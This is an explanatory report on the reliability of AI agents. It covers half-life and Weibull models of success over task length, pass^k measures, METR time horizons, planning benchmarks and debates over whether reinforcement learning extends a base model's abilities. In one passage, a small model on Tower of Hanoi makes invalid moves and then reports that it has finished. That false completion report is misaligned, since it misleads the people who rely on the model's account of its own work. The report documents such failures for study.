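Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggested a simple model in which each agent has a constant hazard rate for each minute a task would take a human. The hazard rate, a term from the statistics of survival times, is the chance of failing in the next stretch of time given no failure so far. Radioactive atoms also have a constant hazard rate, since an atom's chance of decaying in the next minute doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted. Under this model, an agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

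If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon and t is the time a task takes a human, then

P(success) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

and the horizon for any other success rate p is

Tₚ = T₅₀ · ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The ratio ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

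An agent's chance of success falls with each added subtask, just as it falls with each added token in LeCun's formula. Ord used this to explain why an agent with a 50% time horizon of one day, as METR measures it, can't reach a two-day horizon by doing a day's work twice: if it has a 50% chance of finishing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both.

Ord overlaid the curve on METR's first results and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's own logistic curve, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. He made no formal comparison but called for one. The best AI model in that data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon was therefore about a quarter of its 50% horizon, whereas the one-parameter curve predicts a third. Ord thought noise could explain the difference.

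A constant hazard rate does not imply a ceiling on task length, because better agents can have lower hazard rates. With horizons doubling every seven months, Ord calculated that the 80% horizon would reach any given length about a year after the 50% horizon did. The 99% horizon would reach it about four years after the 50% horizon, and each additional nine of reliability would add two years. In METR's early results, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213, which was consistent with a steady delay.

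The humans in METR's data did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate predicts. They succeeded at about half of the tasks around the 1.5-hour mark, which under a constant hazard rate implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate there was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing a failed subtask, or that the graph might mix people of different ability, which would flatten the curve even if each person had a constant hazard rate. He added in a footnote that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could have the same effect on the curves for AI agents.

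### Hamilton's fit and Ord's retraction

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, the next simplest curve in survival analysis. It has a second parameter, the shape k, which lets the hazard rate change as a task goes on:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/T₅₀)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's half-life model. When k is above 1, the hazard rises over time, as it does for a machine that wears out. When k is below 1, the hazard falls over time, so most failures come early and an attempt that survives its first hour is less likely to fail in its second.

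In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published on 4 February, Ord withdrew his hypothesis. He was persuaded because the extra parameter in the better-fitting curve, k, was significantly below 1 for every model. It clustered around 0.6 for the models and was about 0.37 for people. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

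The shape matters a great deal away from the 50% horizon. This table gives the success rates that the formula implies for three performers with the same 50% horizon:

| Shape | Task a tenth as long as the horizon | Task four times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 93% | 6% |
| Typical agent (k = 0.6) | 84% | 20% |
| People (k = 0.37) | 74% | 31% |

An agent with a low k therefore does better on very long tasks, and worse on short ones, than the half-life model predicts. This is bad for anyone who needs high reliability, because the 99% horizon falls among the short tasks.

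The fits also indicate that nearly all the improvement between generations of agents came from a change in the Weibull's scale parameter, which lowers the hazard by the same factor at every point in a task. The shape parameter hardly changed, so successive rounds of training moved the whole curve towards longer tasks without making it more like the human one. Training doesn't account for all of the gain, because METR's series changes harnesses and computation budgets along with models. If the shape stays fixed, so does the ratio between the 50% and 99% horizons. Both then double at the same rate, and the 99% horizon reaches a given task length a constant time after the 50% horizon does.

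Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled Ord because it had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A more human shape would produce that pattern, so he was quite sure its k would be low. Hamilton's estimate of k was about the same as for other agents, though the estimate for any one model is noisy because each has so few results.

### An agent with a 16-hour horizon

For an agent whose 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, the half-life model and the Weibull curve give very different estimates of its reliability on shorter tasks, and METR's logistic curve gives a third. The logistic curve also needs a slope. The table uses 0.8, which is about the slope that fits GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

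| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 14 minutes |
| Logistic, slope 0.8 | 2.8 hours | 1 hour | 3 minutes |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes | 50 seconds |

METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes and its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. The ratio is therefore at most 0.19, well below the one-third that a constant hazard requires. The ratio is little help in deciding which of the other two curves is right, because METR reads its 80% horizons off a fitted logistic curve.

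Estimates of 99% horizons depend heavily on the choice of curve. Hamilton found that the logistic fitted METR's data only slightly better than the Weibull, yet the 99% horizon Ord quotes under the Weibull is one-twentieth of the one under the logistic. Ord slightly favours the Weibull as more plausible a priori, and calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

### Succeeding every time

An agent with a 50% success rate may have an even chance on every task, or it may always succeed on half of them and always fail on the rest. Only repeated attempts at the same tasks can show which.

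*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual measure of reliability, pass^k. The benchmark simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The agent reads a policy document, talks to a customer played by another language model, and uses tools to look up and change records in a database. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent's replies included the information the customer needed. Pass^k is the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one does. It suits a programmer who can test several solutions and keep the one that works, but a customer who asks for a refund gets only one attempt.

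If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate of pass^k for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from c. An agent that succeeds on six of eight attempts has an estimated pass^2 of 15/28, or 54%. Its pass@2 is 96%.

GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in mid-2024, succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but succeeded on all eight attempts only about 25% of the time. People have often cited this drop as a sign of how erratic agents are, and for a shop owner it is. The agent must also have solved a good number of the tasks almost every time, because if each attempt at every task had had an independent 61% chance of success, it would have succeeded on all eight attempts just 2% of the time.

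METR's tasks show the same pattern. Nguyen and Fithian found that when one agent attempted the same task repeatedly, its runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. That figure would be about 60% if the chance of success depended only on the agent and the length of the task. Much of what looks like chance in a 50% horizon is therefore a stable difference between tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't.

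### What the horizon curve hides

These stable differences undermine the conclusion that an agent's hazard rate falls as it works. Suppose tasks of every length come in two equally common types, hard and easy. The agent has a constant hazard rate on each type, with a half-life of one hour on hard tasks and ten hours on easy ones.

| Task length | Hard variety | Easy variety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
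| 1 hour | 50% | 93% | 72% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 87% | 56% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 76% | 41% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 57% | 29% |

The average success rate drops from 100% to 41% over the first four hours, a relative loss of 59%, and from 41% to 29% over the next four, a relative loss of 30%. The hazard does not fall during any attempt. The average makes it appear to fall because the successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easy variety.

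Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that, for any logistic or Weibull horizon curve, the data can set a lower limit on the shape k within a task but no upper limit. A Weibull fit of 0.6 shows only that the within-task k is at least 0.6, so it could equally be 1 or 2. When Zhao simulated an agent with a constant hazard (k = 1) on tasks of varying difficulty, the fitted k was 0.53.

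Repeated runs can supply the missing information. If the agent in the example above attempts each four-hour task twice, both attempts succeed on 0.4% of the hard tasks and 57% of the easy ones. The average is 29%, the same as the success rate for a single attempt at eight hours. Requiring two successes doubles the agent's cumulative risk, and so does doubling the task's length if the hazard is constant. Doubling the risk takes more than twice the length if the hazard falls during a task, and less than twice if it rises.

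In Zhao's model, with S(t) for the chance that one attempt at a task of length t succeeds, this becomes

pass^2 at length t = S(2^(1/k) · t)

The multiplier 2^(1/k) is 2 when the hazard is constant (k = 1), about 3.2 when it falls with k = 0.6, and about 1.4 when it rises with k = 2.

Zhao estimated the multiplier from METR's public data on individual runs. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was about 1.4 (95% interval 1.2 to 1.9). The main analyses found no support for a falling hazard, since no model's interval was entirely above 2. Among models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, the interval was entirely below 2 for all five on METR's older tasks and for nine of ten on the newer ones. Zhao also cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, in which requiring four successes in a row shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.4. A constant hazard would have shortened it by a factor of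 4.

The case for a rising hazard is weaker than those counts suggest. Runs launched together may fail together because of a shared fault unrelated to the task, such as a server outage. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, all five models on the older tasks still had intervals below 2, but only three of the five that could be tested on the newer tasks did. When Zhao kept only the newer tasks whose lengths came from timed human attempts, none of the ten models had an interval below 2. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length and that the overall success curve is logistic. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code.

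A further assumption is that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. If it doesn't, a multiplier below 2 may only mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. METR never observes the same task at two lengths, so its data cannot separate this explanation from a hazard that rises as mistakes accumulate. To separate them, Zhao proposes cutting tasks into nested portions and running each portion several times.

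Hamilton's curve still describes reasonably well how success varies across METR's tasks, and the reliability figures based on it don't depend on what happens within a task. But the explanation for the curve is now in doubt. The stable shape he found may even reflect METR's tasks more than the agents, since every model faced much the same mix of easy and hard tasks.

### Reliability across model generations

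Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Princeton computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI claims, have long argued that average success rates hide what matters to users. In *New Paper*, they and Rabanser call this problem the "capability-reliability gap". They set out to measure it with three other colleagues.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and work with files, and at each of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The study left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. All models used the same harness within each benchmark.

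Their overall score averages consistency between attempts, robustness to changes such as a reworded request, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. This score improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, although they were more accurate.

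This is the strongest evidence that reliability has lagged, but it is easy to misread. The researchers designed their scores to be independent of accuracy. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

which is 1 when it always succeeds and also 1 when it always fails. An agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it four times in five sees its consistency fall from 1 to 0.36, though most users would prefer the newer agent. The least accurate agent in the tracker, at 16.7%, scores 0.80 for consistency, and the most accurate, at 80.0%, scores 0.85.

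If the accuracy and consistency columns average the same runs, they imply a pass^2 of about 10% for the least accurate agent and 75% for the most accurate. So the small gains Rabanser and colleagues report are compatible with a large rise in how often an agent succeeds twice at the same task.

The study shows that even the newest models can complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to approach a task. Models trained to reason were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

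If agents fail on the same tasks each time, a user could give them only the tasks they can do, but someone would have to know in advance which tasks those are. The agents' average confidence has come closer to their average success rate. Newer agents are also better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, where the tasks are more uniform, but not noticeably better on GAIA.

### Longer versions of the same work

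GAIA and τ-bench tasks are short, so these results don't show how reliability changes as tasks get longer. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) built 396 tasks in four bands based on how long they take a person, from under five minutes to over two hours. They ran ten open models three times on each task in two harnesses, and found that reliability generally fell as tasks got longer.

The effect of task length depended heavily on the type of work. In software engineering, the average share of a task that agents completed fell from 0.90 in the shortest band to 0.44 in the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71, which suggests that length alone did not cause the failures. Two hours of merging spreadsheets may consist of many similar, separable steps, while the parts of a two-hour programming task tend to depend on one another.

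In the harness comparison, one harness gave the agent a simple external memory of earlier events in the task, which ought to help most on long tasks. But on the longest tasks, it improved none of the ten models' scores and lowered some. A better-designed memory might still make these models reliable.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) comes closer to the experiment Zhao wants because it lengthens tasks within the same family. Across nine models, success rates fell steadily as tasks got longer, wherever the task was not trivial for the model. For the strongest models, the decline was gentle on one family of tasks and clearer on another, which involved keeping a ledger. An agent that looked dependable at 8 steps could fail almost every time at 32, and its results on the shorter version did little to predict this.

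### Scoring length and reliability separately

The claim that task length itself would cap agents has failed. When Ord, who never predicted such a cap, proposed the half-life model, the longest 50% horizon in his data was 59 minutes. A year later, METR measured a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Any given agent still does worse on longer tasks, and in some kinds of work much worse, but with each generation the decline has begun at longer tasks.

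The claim that high reliability would lag far behind occasional success still holds at 80% reliability. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is at most a fifth of its 50% horizon. However, the lag is modest in calendar time. GPT-5 reached a 50% horizon of about three hours in August 2025, and Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of that length by May 2026, about nine months later. Ord had expected a lag of about a year.

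The claim cannot yet be tested at 99% reliability. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails on fewer than 1% of tasks of a given length, a tester needs about 300 different tasks of that length and no failures. METR's January set has 228 tasks of all lengths. The scoring would also have to be nearly perfect, since a benchmark with faulty answers in one task out of fifty cannot measure a 1% failure rate. Until such a test exists, estimates of how long the 99% horizon trails the 50% horizon depend on the assumed failure curve. If horizons double every 131 days, as METR estimated in January, the lag is about two years under a constant hazard and more than three and a half years under a Weibull distribution with shape 0.6.

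Training could shorten that delay, since reinforcement learning in the office-task experiment by Yu and colleagues improved repeated success more than occasional success.

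## Planning and multi-step reasoning

An agent can carry out every step correctly and still fail because it chose the wrong steps. In computer science, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Classical planners are programs that search through possible sequences to find one that works. Between 2023 and 2025, three groups of researchers claimed that language models could not plan or reason through many steps, or could do so only up to a certain problem size. All three ran experiments that others could repeat.

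### Blocksworld and its disguised version

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his co-authors made the bluntest claim in the title of a 2024 paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. Much of the evidence came from tests his group had described in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023). The main test was Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time to build a given stack and can only pick up a block that has nothing on top of it. The researchers wrote 600 problems with three to five blocks each. Their prompt listed every action, when the model could use it and what it would change. A program called VAL checked the model's plan.

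GPT-4 solved 206 of the 600 problems, or 34%, when the prompt included one worked example. Of 50 people who each tried one problem, 39 succeeded. Training the older GPT-3 on 1,000 solved problems raised the number it solved from 6 to 122. The paper called this a limited effect, although it was a twentyfold improvement from a small dataset.

Valmeekam and colleagues then disguised the block-stacking problems by changing the names. "Pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", and a block on the table had the property "planet". This does not affect a classical planner, which treats names as arbitrary labels. Without a worked example, GPT-4 solved 210 of the original problems but only one of the disguised ones. The researchers concluded that any success GPT-4 had came from matching familiar patterns, not from reasoning about what actions do. The human volunteers saw only the original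 version, so nobody knows how much the new names would have lowered their score.

Kambhampati also claimed that a model becomes useful once an outside program checks its plans. The researchers took 50 Blocksworld problems that GPT-4 had failed and had one such program, VAL, point out the errors in each new plan. GPT-4 solved 41 of the problems within 15 rounds. On problems with disguised names, it solved only 5 of 50. VAL is part of the harness, so the gain on ordinary Blocksworld did not come from training.

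### Reasoning models on the same tests

In a 2024 follow-up, Kambhampati's group tested OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length, and found a significant improvement. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that a later model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, averaged about 97% on four sets of problems from PlanBench, the public version of the group's tests. One of the four sets was disguised Blocksworld, and the model did about as well on it as on the others. A harness built around PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems, made almost no difference to Gemini's scores, but it raised GPT-5-mini's average from 77% to 92% and also helped the larger GPT-5.4 a great deal.

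PlanBench had become too easy to reveal the best models' limits. Its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and VAL only scored their answers. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem. The researchers later added Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model.

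| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu won its track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, so Gemini's score is strong. Every model that had solved any problems still solved fewer with random names, but the best model solved only 14 fewer.

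Gemini's written reasoning shows that it consistently identified four of the eight disguised domains from the structure of their rules, including the box-pushing game Sokoban, and never identified the other four. Disguising the problems reduced the number it solved from 104 to 97 in the domains it identified and from 141 to 134 in the others. Since it lost seven problems in each group, recognition can't explain much of its success.

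Kambhampati's claim that language models cannot plan by themselves has therefore failed. A weaker version still holds, because Gemini failed on 115 of the ordinary problems and a verifier would have caught those bad plans before anyone acted on them. Classical planners also run on one processor core and often finish in seconds, while the models need clusters of expensive chips. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, and they say classical planners keep a decisive lead there.

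The models improved without a harness, which leaves training and inference compute as explanations. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's large gain over GPT-4.1 probably came from its training for reasoning. That is likely, but models trained this way also write far more before they answer, and Gemini sometimes used its full allowance of 65,536 tokens on one problem. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of training from that of inference compute.

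### Faith and Fate

Kambhampati's group inferred pattern matching from the effect of changing names. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed how the matching could work and looked for signs of it in training data. They studied how transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models, multiply multi-digit numbers, solve logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choose numbers from a list to get the largest possible sum without picking two neighbours.

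Each task can be drawn as a graph in which every intermediate result has arrows from the results it depends on. Dziri and colleagues claimed that a transformer matches parts of this graph to parts that appeared in its training data, instead of learning the general rules for computing it. If so, the transformer should do well on problems made of familiar parts, but its accuracy should collapse as the graph gets deeper, because deep problems contain combinations that were not in the training data.

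"Faith and Fate" (2023) tested language models on multiplication, logic grid puzzles and a dynamic programming problem, and found that accuracy on all three fell to nearly zero as the problems grew. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. After training on about 1.8 million multiplications, GPT-3 was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had been trained on, but failed on larger ones. Training it to write out the intermediate steps didn't fix this, and neither did training it far past the point where its scores levelled off, which cost $50,000 in one run.

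Two further findings support the explanation. The partial computations behind the trained model's correct answers had appeared in its training data much more often than those behind its wrong answers. And on four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size it hadn't practised, 82.3% of its correct answers followed working that contained at least one mistake, so the model could not have derived those answers from the working.

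Dziri and colleagues also offered a proof that errors must build up. Let ε be the chance that a step goes wrong, and c the highest chance that a calculation already off course returns to the right value. As the number of steps grows, the chance of a correct answer can't stay above

c / (c + ε)

Miranda's two-state model of recovery has the same limit. Dziri and colleagues assumed that c, the chance of recovering from an error at each step, is far smaller than ε, the chance of making one, because a wrong number in the middle of a multiplication becomes right again only by luck. With ε at 1% and c at 0.01%, the limit is an accuracy of about 1%. The pessimistic conclusion therefore assumes that the language model doesn't check its work.

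Later results are hard to explain by matching alone. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote one valid plan of 1,729 steps. In Dziri's data, matches between test problems and training data became extremely rare at large depths, so a whole computation of that length is very unlikely to have appeared in training. Gemini did use the well-known Blocksworld recipe of putting every block on the table and building the goal from scratch. But applying a general recipe to new cases is the ability that Dziri and colleagues had found missing.

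The claim by Dziri and colleagues held in part. Pattern matching explains the failures of GPT-3 and GPT-4 well, and the best models still do worse on larger problems. But transformers were not permanently limited to pattern matching, and the researchers had said only that transformers "could be inherently limited" in their basic form. GPT-3 had learned to imitate written steps, whereas the later models practised reasoning through reinforcement learning. This suggests that the type of training mattered, although the later models could also use more computation on each problem.

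### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, researchers at Apple claimed to have found a limit for these reasoning models too. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules, with 25 attempts at each size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both scored about zero. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers thought this pointed to a fundamental barrier.

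The puzzle that attracted most attention was Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, never puts a larger disk on a smaller one, and has to bring the whole stack to another peg. To move n disks, you first move the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, then the largest to its destination, then the smaller ones on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves,

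M(n) = 2 · M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Three disks need 7 moves and ten disks need 1,023. An attempt counts only if every move is legal and the stack ends up in the right place. With a constant chance e of error per move, LeCun's formula puts the chance of solving the puzzle at

(1 − e)^(2ⁿ − 1)

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of success. The last column of the table uses an estimate of ten tokens per move.

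| Disks | Moves | Solved at 99% accuracy per move | Solved at 99.9% | Tokens for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 310 |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 1,270 |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | practically 0 | 0.03% | 81,910 |

A model that gets 99% of its moves right will usually solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with five disks but almost never with ten, because the solution is much longer. Its score drops sharply as disks are added, even though its accuracy per move stays the same. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes an example from a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the seven-disk puzzle. The model made 22 correct moves, put a disk on a smaller one at move 23, continued with invalid moves and reported at move 63 that it had finished. It scored zero, the same as if its first move had been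 wrong.

A constant error rate explains some of Apple's results. With ten disks, the first mistake typically came at around move 100, as an error rate of 1% would produce. But with twelve disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50. The shortest solution for twelve disks begins with the same 1,023 moves as the one for ten, so a constant error rate would put the first mistake at about the same move in both. The larger puzzle seems to have made the model worse at identical moves.

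### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The best-known reply to Apple's paper, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. Lawsen, who credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, argued that the models had run into limits on the length of their answers. At ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the Tower of Hanoi solution with 12 disks but not with 13. Apple's original experiments had included puzzles with more than 12 disks, which the researchers later removed.

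Output token limits can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the answer needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged the gap and suggested that models cut their answers short before they have to, quoting one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues answered that the first wrong move usually comes long before the end of the solution, so the models had failed before length became a problem. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) supported them in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position, and it still began to fail at about eight disks.

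Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. Nearly all the programs were correct, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. The Apple researchers objected that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence of reasoning. They had also found that putting the algorithm in the prompt didn't help, and the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Together, the two results suggest that the models could state the procedure but couldn't carry out hundreds of its steps themselves. In Sinha and colleagues' terms, that is a failure of execution rather than planning.

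Apple conceded more on River Crossing, another of the four puzzles. Pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. Lawsen pointed out that with three seats the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and that Apple had scored the models as failing on these impossible cases. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases but replied that their main finding was unaffected, since most models had already collapsed at three pairs, which need only 11 moves.

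Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the puzzle with solvable cases only. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat with four seats. That solution is long but easy to find, because two pairs can always cross together and one pair can row back, and these steps repeat. It also handled the two-seat puzzles, including the three-pair case that the models in Apple's study had failed. It did worst with four or five pairs and three seats, where few sequences work and the model has to search for one. For these puzzles, the amount of search required predicts failure better than the number of moves does.

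Apple's claim was partly right. The 2025 models did collapse, and others reproduced the collapse on Tower of Hanoi. But the River Crossing threshold applied only to particular models, and GPT-5's plan of 1,729 steps is longer than the solution for ten disks. Neither group tested a 2026 model on Tower of Hanoi, so the eight-disk threshold has not been scored for current systems.

### A million moves without an error

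*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025), from Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin, reported a solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system, called MAKER, makes a fresh call to a language model for every move and passes on only the information needed for that move, so earlier text can't confuse the model.

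For each move the system collects several answers and accepts the first one to lead every rival by k votes. It throws away answers whose form looks suspicious, since a badly formatted answer is more likely to be wrong in other ways too. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

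If each answer has a 99% chance of being right (p = 99%), a single chain of answers has practically no chance of getting a million moves right. Requiring the chosen move to lead by four votes cuts the chance of a wrong move to about one in 96 million, so the whole solution succeeds about 99% of the time. The formula assumes that the votes are independent and that the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. If the second assumption fails, more votes make the result worse.

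Meyerson and colleagues divided the task into steps themselves and found that small models without special reasoning training were good enough to execute them. They left open how a system might find the steps on its own. MAKER therefore shows that a harness can make execution almost perfect when someone already knows the steps. It doesn't test whether end-to-end training can teach a model to plan, and it isn't evidence against Apple's claim, which concerned models working alone.

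### Planning errors in working agents

All these puzzles give the model a complete set of rules. Valmeekam and colleagues divided planning into two parts: finding out which actions are available and what they do, and putting those actions in an order that works. Blocksworld tests only the ordering. An agent navigating a website or a company's database must do both, often with incomplete information.

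Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied why AI agents fail at long tasks in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. They collected more than 3,100 attempts by agents built on GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models in four settings: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As they added subtasks, success rates first held steady or declined gradually, then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came very early on websites and later with operating systems and databases.

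The researchers sorted the failures into seven types. Four that arise while the agent carries out the task made up 72.5% of failures: misreading the environment, misunderstanding the instructions, planning badly and building on earlier mistakes. The other 27.5% came from limited memory, forgotten constraints and false assumptions. Wang and colleagues report that planning and memory errors came to dominate as tasks got longer. In one example of bad planning, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before it had finished copying the data.

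These proportions are rough. A language model did the sorting, and the researchers compared its labels with a person's on only 40 failed attempts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.84 between the model and the person but only 0.61 between two human experts. The types also overlap, since an agent that forgets an instruction and then makes a plan that violates it has arguably failed at both memory and planning.

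Even so, the study is good evidence that agents built on 2025 models still failed because of bad planning, while models of the same generation were solving hard planning problems whose rules were fully stated. Wang and colleagues also argue that stronger base models alone are unlikely to fix this. Their experiments don't test that prediction, because they didn't compare successive generations of models. Running the same tasks in the same harness with models from late 2026 would test it directly.

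## Whether training can exceed the base model

Training for reasoning turned models that could barely plan into rivals of classical planners. It may have taught them something new, or it may only have made them find more often the solutions they could already reach on a lucky attempt. In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues, based mainly at Tsinghua University, argued for the second explanation in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models from before and after reinforcement learning, varying the number of attempts allowed at each problem. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them.

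If this holds in general, more reinforcement learning would make an agent more dependable without widening the range of tasks it can do beyond the base model's. The claim concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer or runs the code.

### Counting successes over many attempts

The comparison rests on pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p,

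pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A base model that solves a task in 2% of attempts has about a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers make n attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

For each problem, the pass@k estimate is the share of all possible sets of k sampled attempts that contain at least one correct attempt. With 5 correct attempts out of 256, the estimate is 2% for pass@1 and 77% for pass@64. The overall pass@k is the average of these estimates over all problems.

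When k equals n, each problem scores 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 if none did. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k they plotted, so the last point on each curve depends partly on luck. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a run of 256. Two such runs would give that problem different scores nearly half the time.

A base model can overtake a trained one when both get more attempts only if training made the model less likely to solve some problems. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Training raises the success rate on the first to 95% and lowers it on the second to zero. On a single attempt, the trained model averages 47.5% and the base model 16%. With seven or more attempts at each problem, the base model has the higher average,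 because the trained model never solves the second problem and so can't average more than 50%.

### What Yue and colleagues measured

Most of the models came from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and one was an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The researchers tested them on six sets of mathematics problems, several programming benchmarks, and mathematics problems with pictures. The largest k was 128 for some of the mathematics sets and 1,024 for competition problems such as those from AIME, an American contest for school students. On the Minerva mathematics set, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. On AIME, trained models were nearly 30 points ahead at the smallest k but behind at the largest.

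Longer training raised the score when the model had one attempt at each problem but lowered it when the model had many. The table shows results for one 7-billion-parameter model on 821 competition-style problems that were not used in this training.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
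| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

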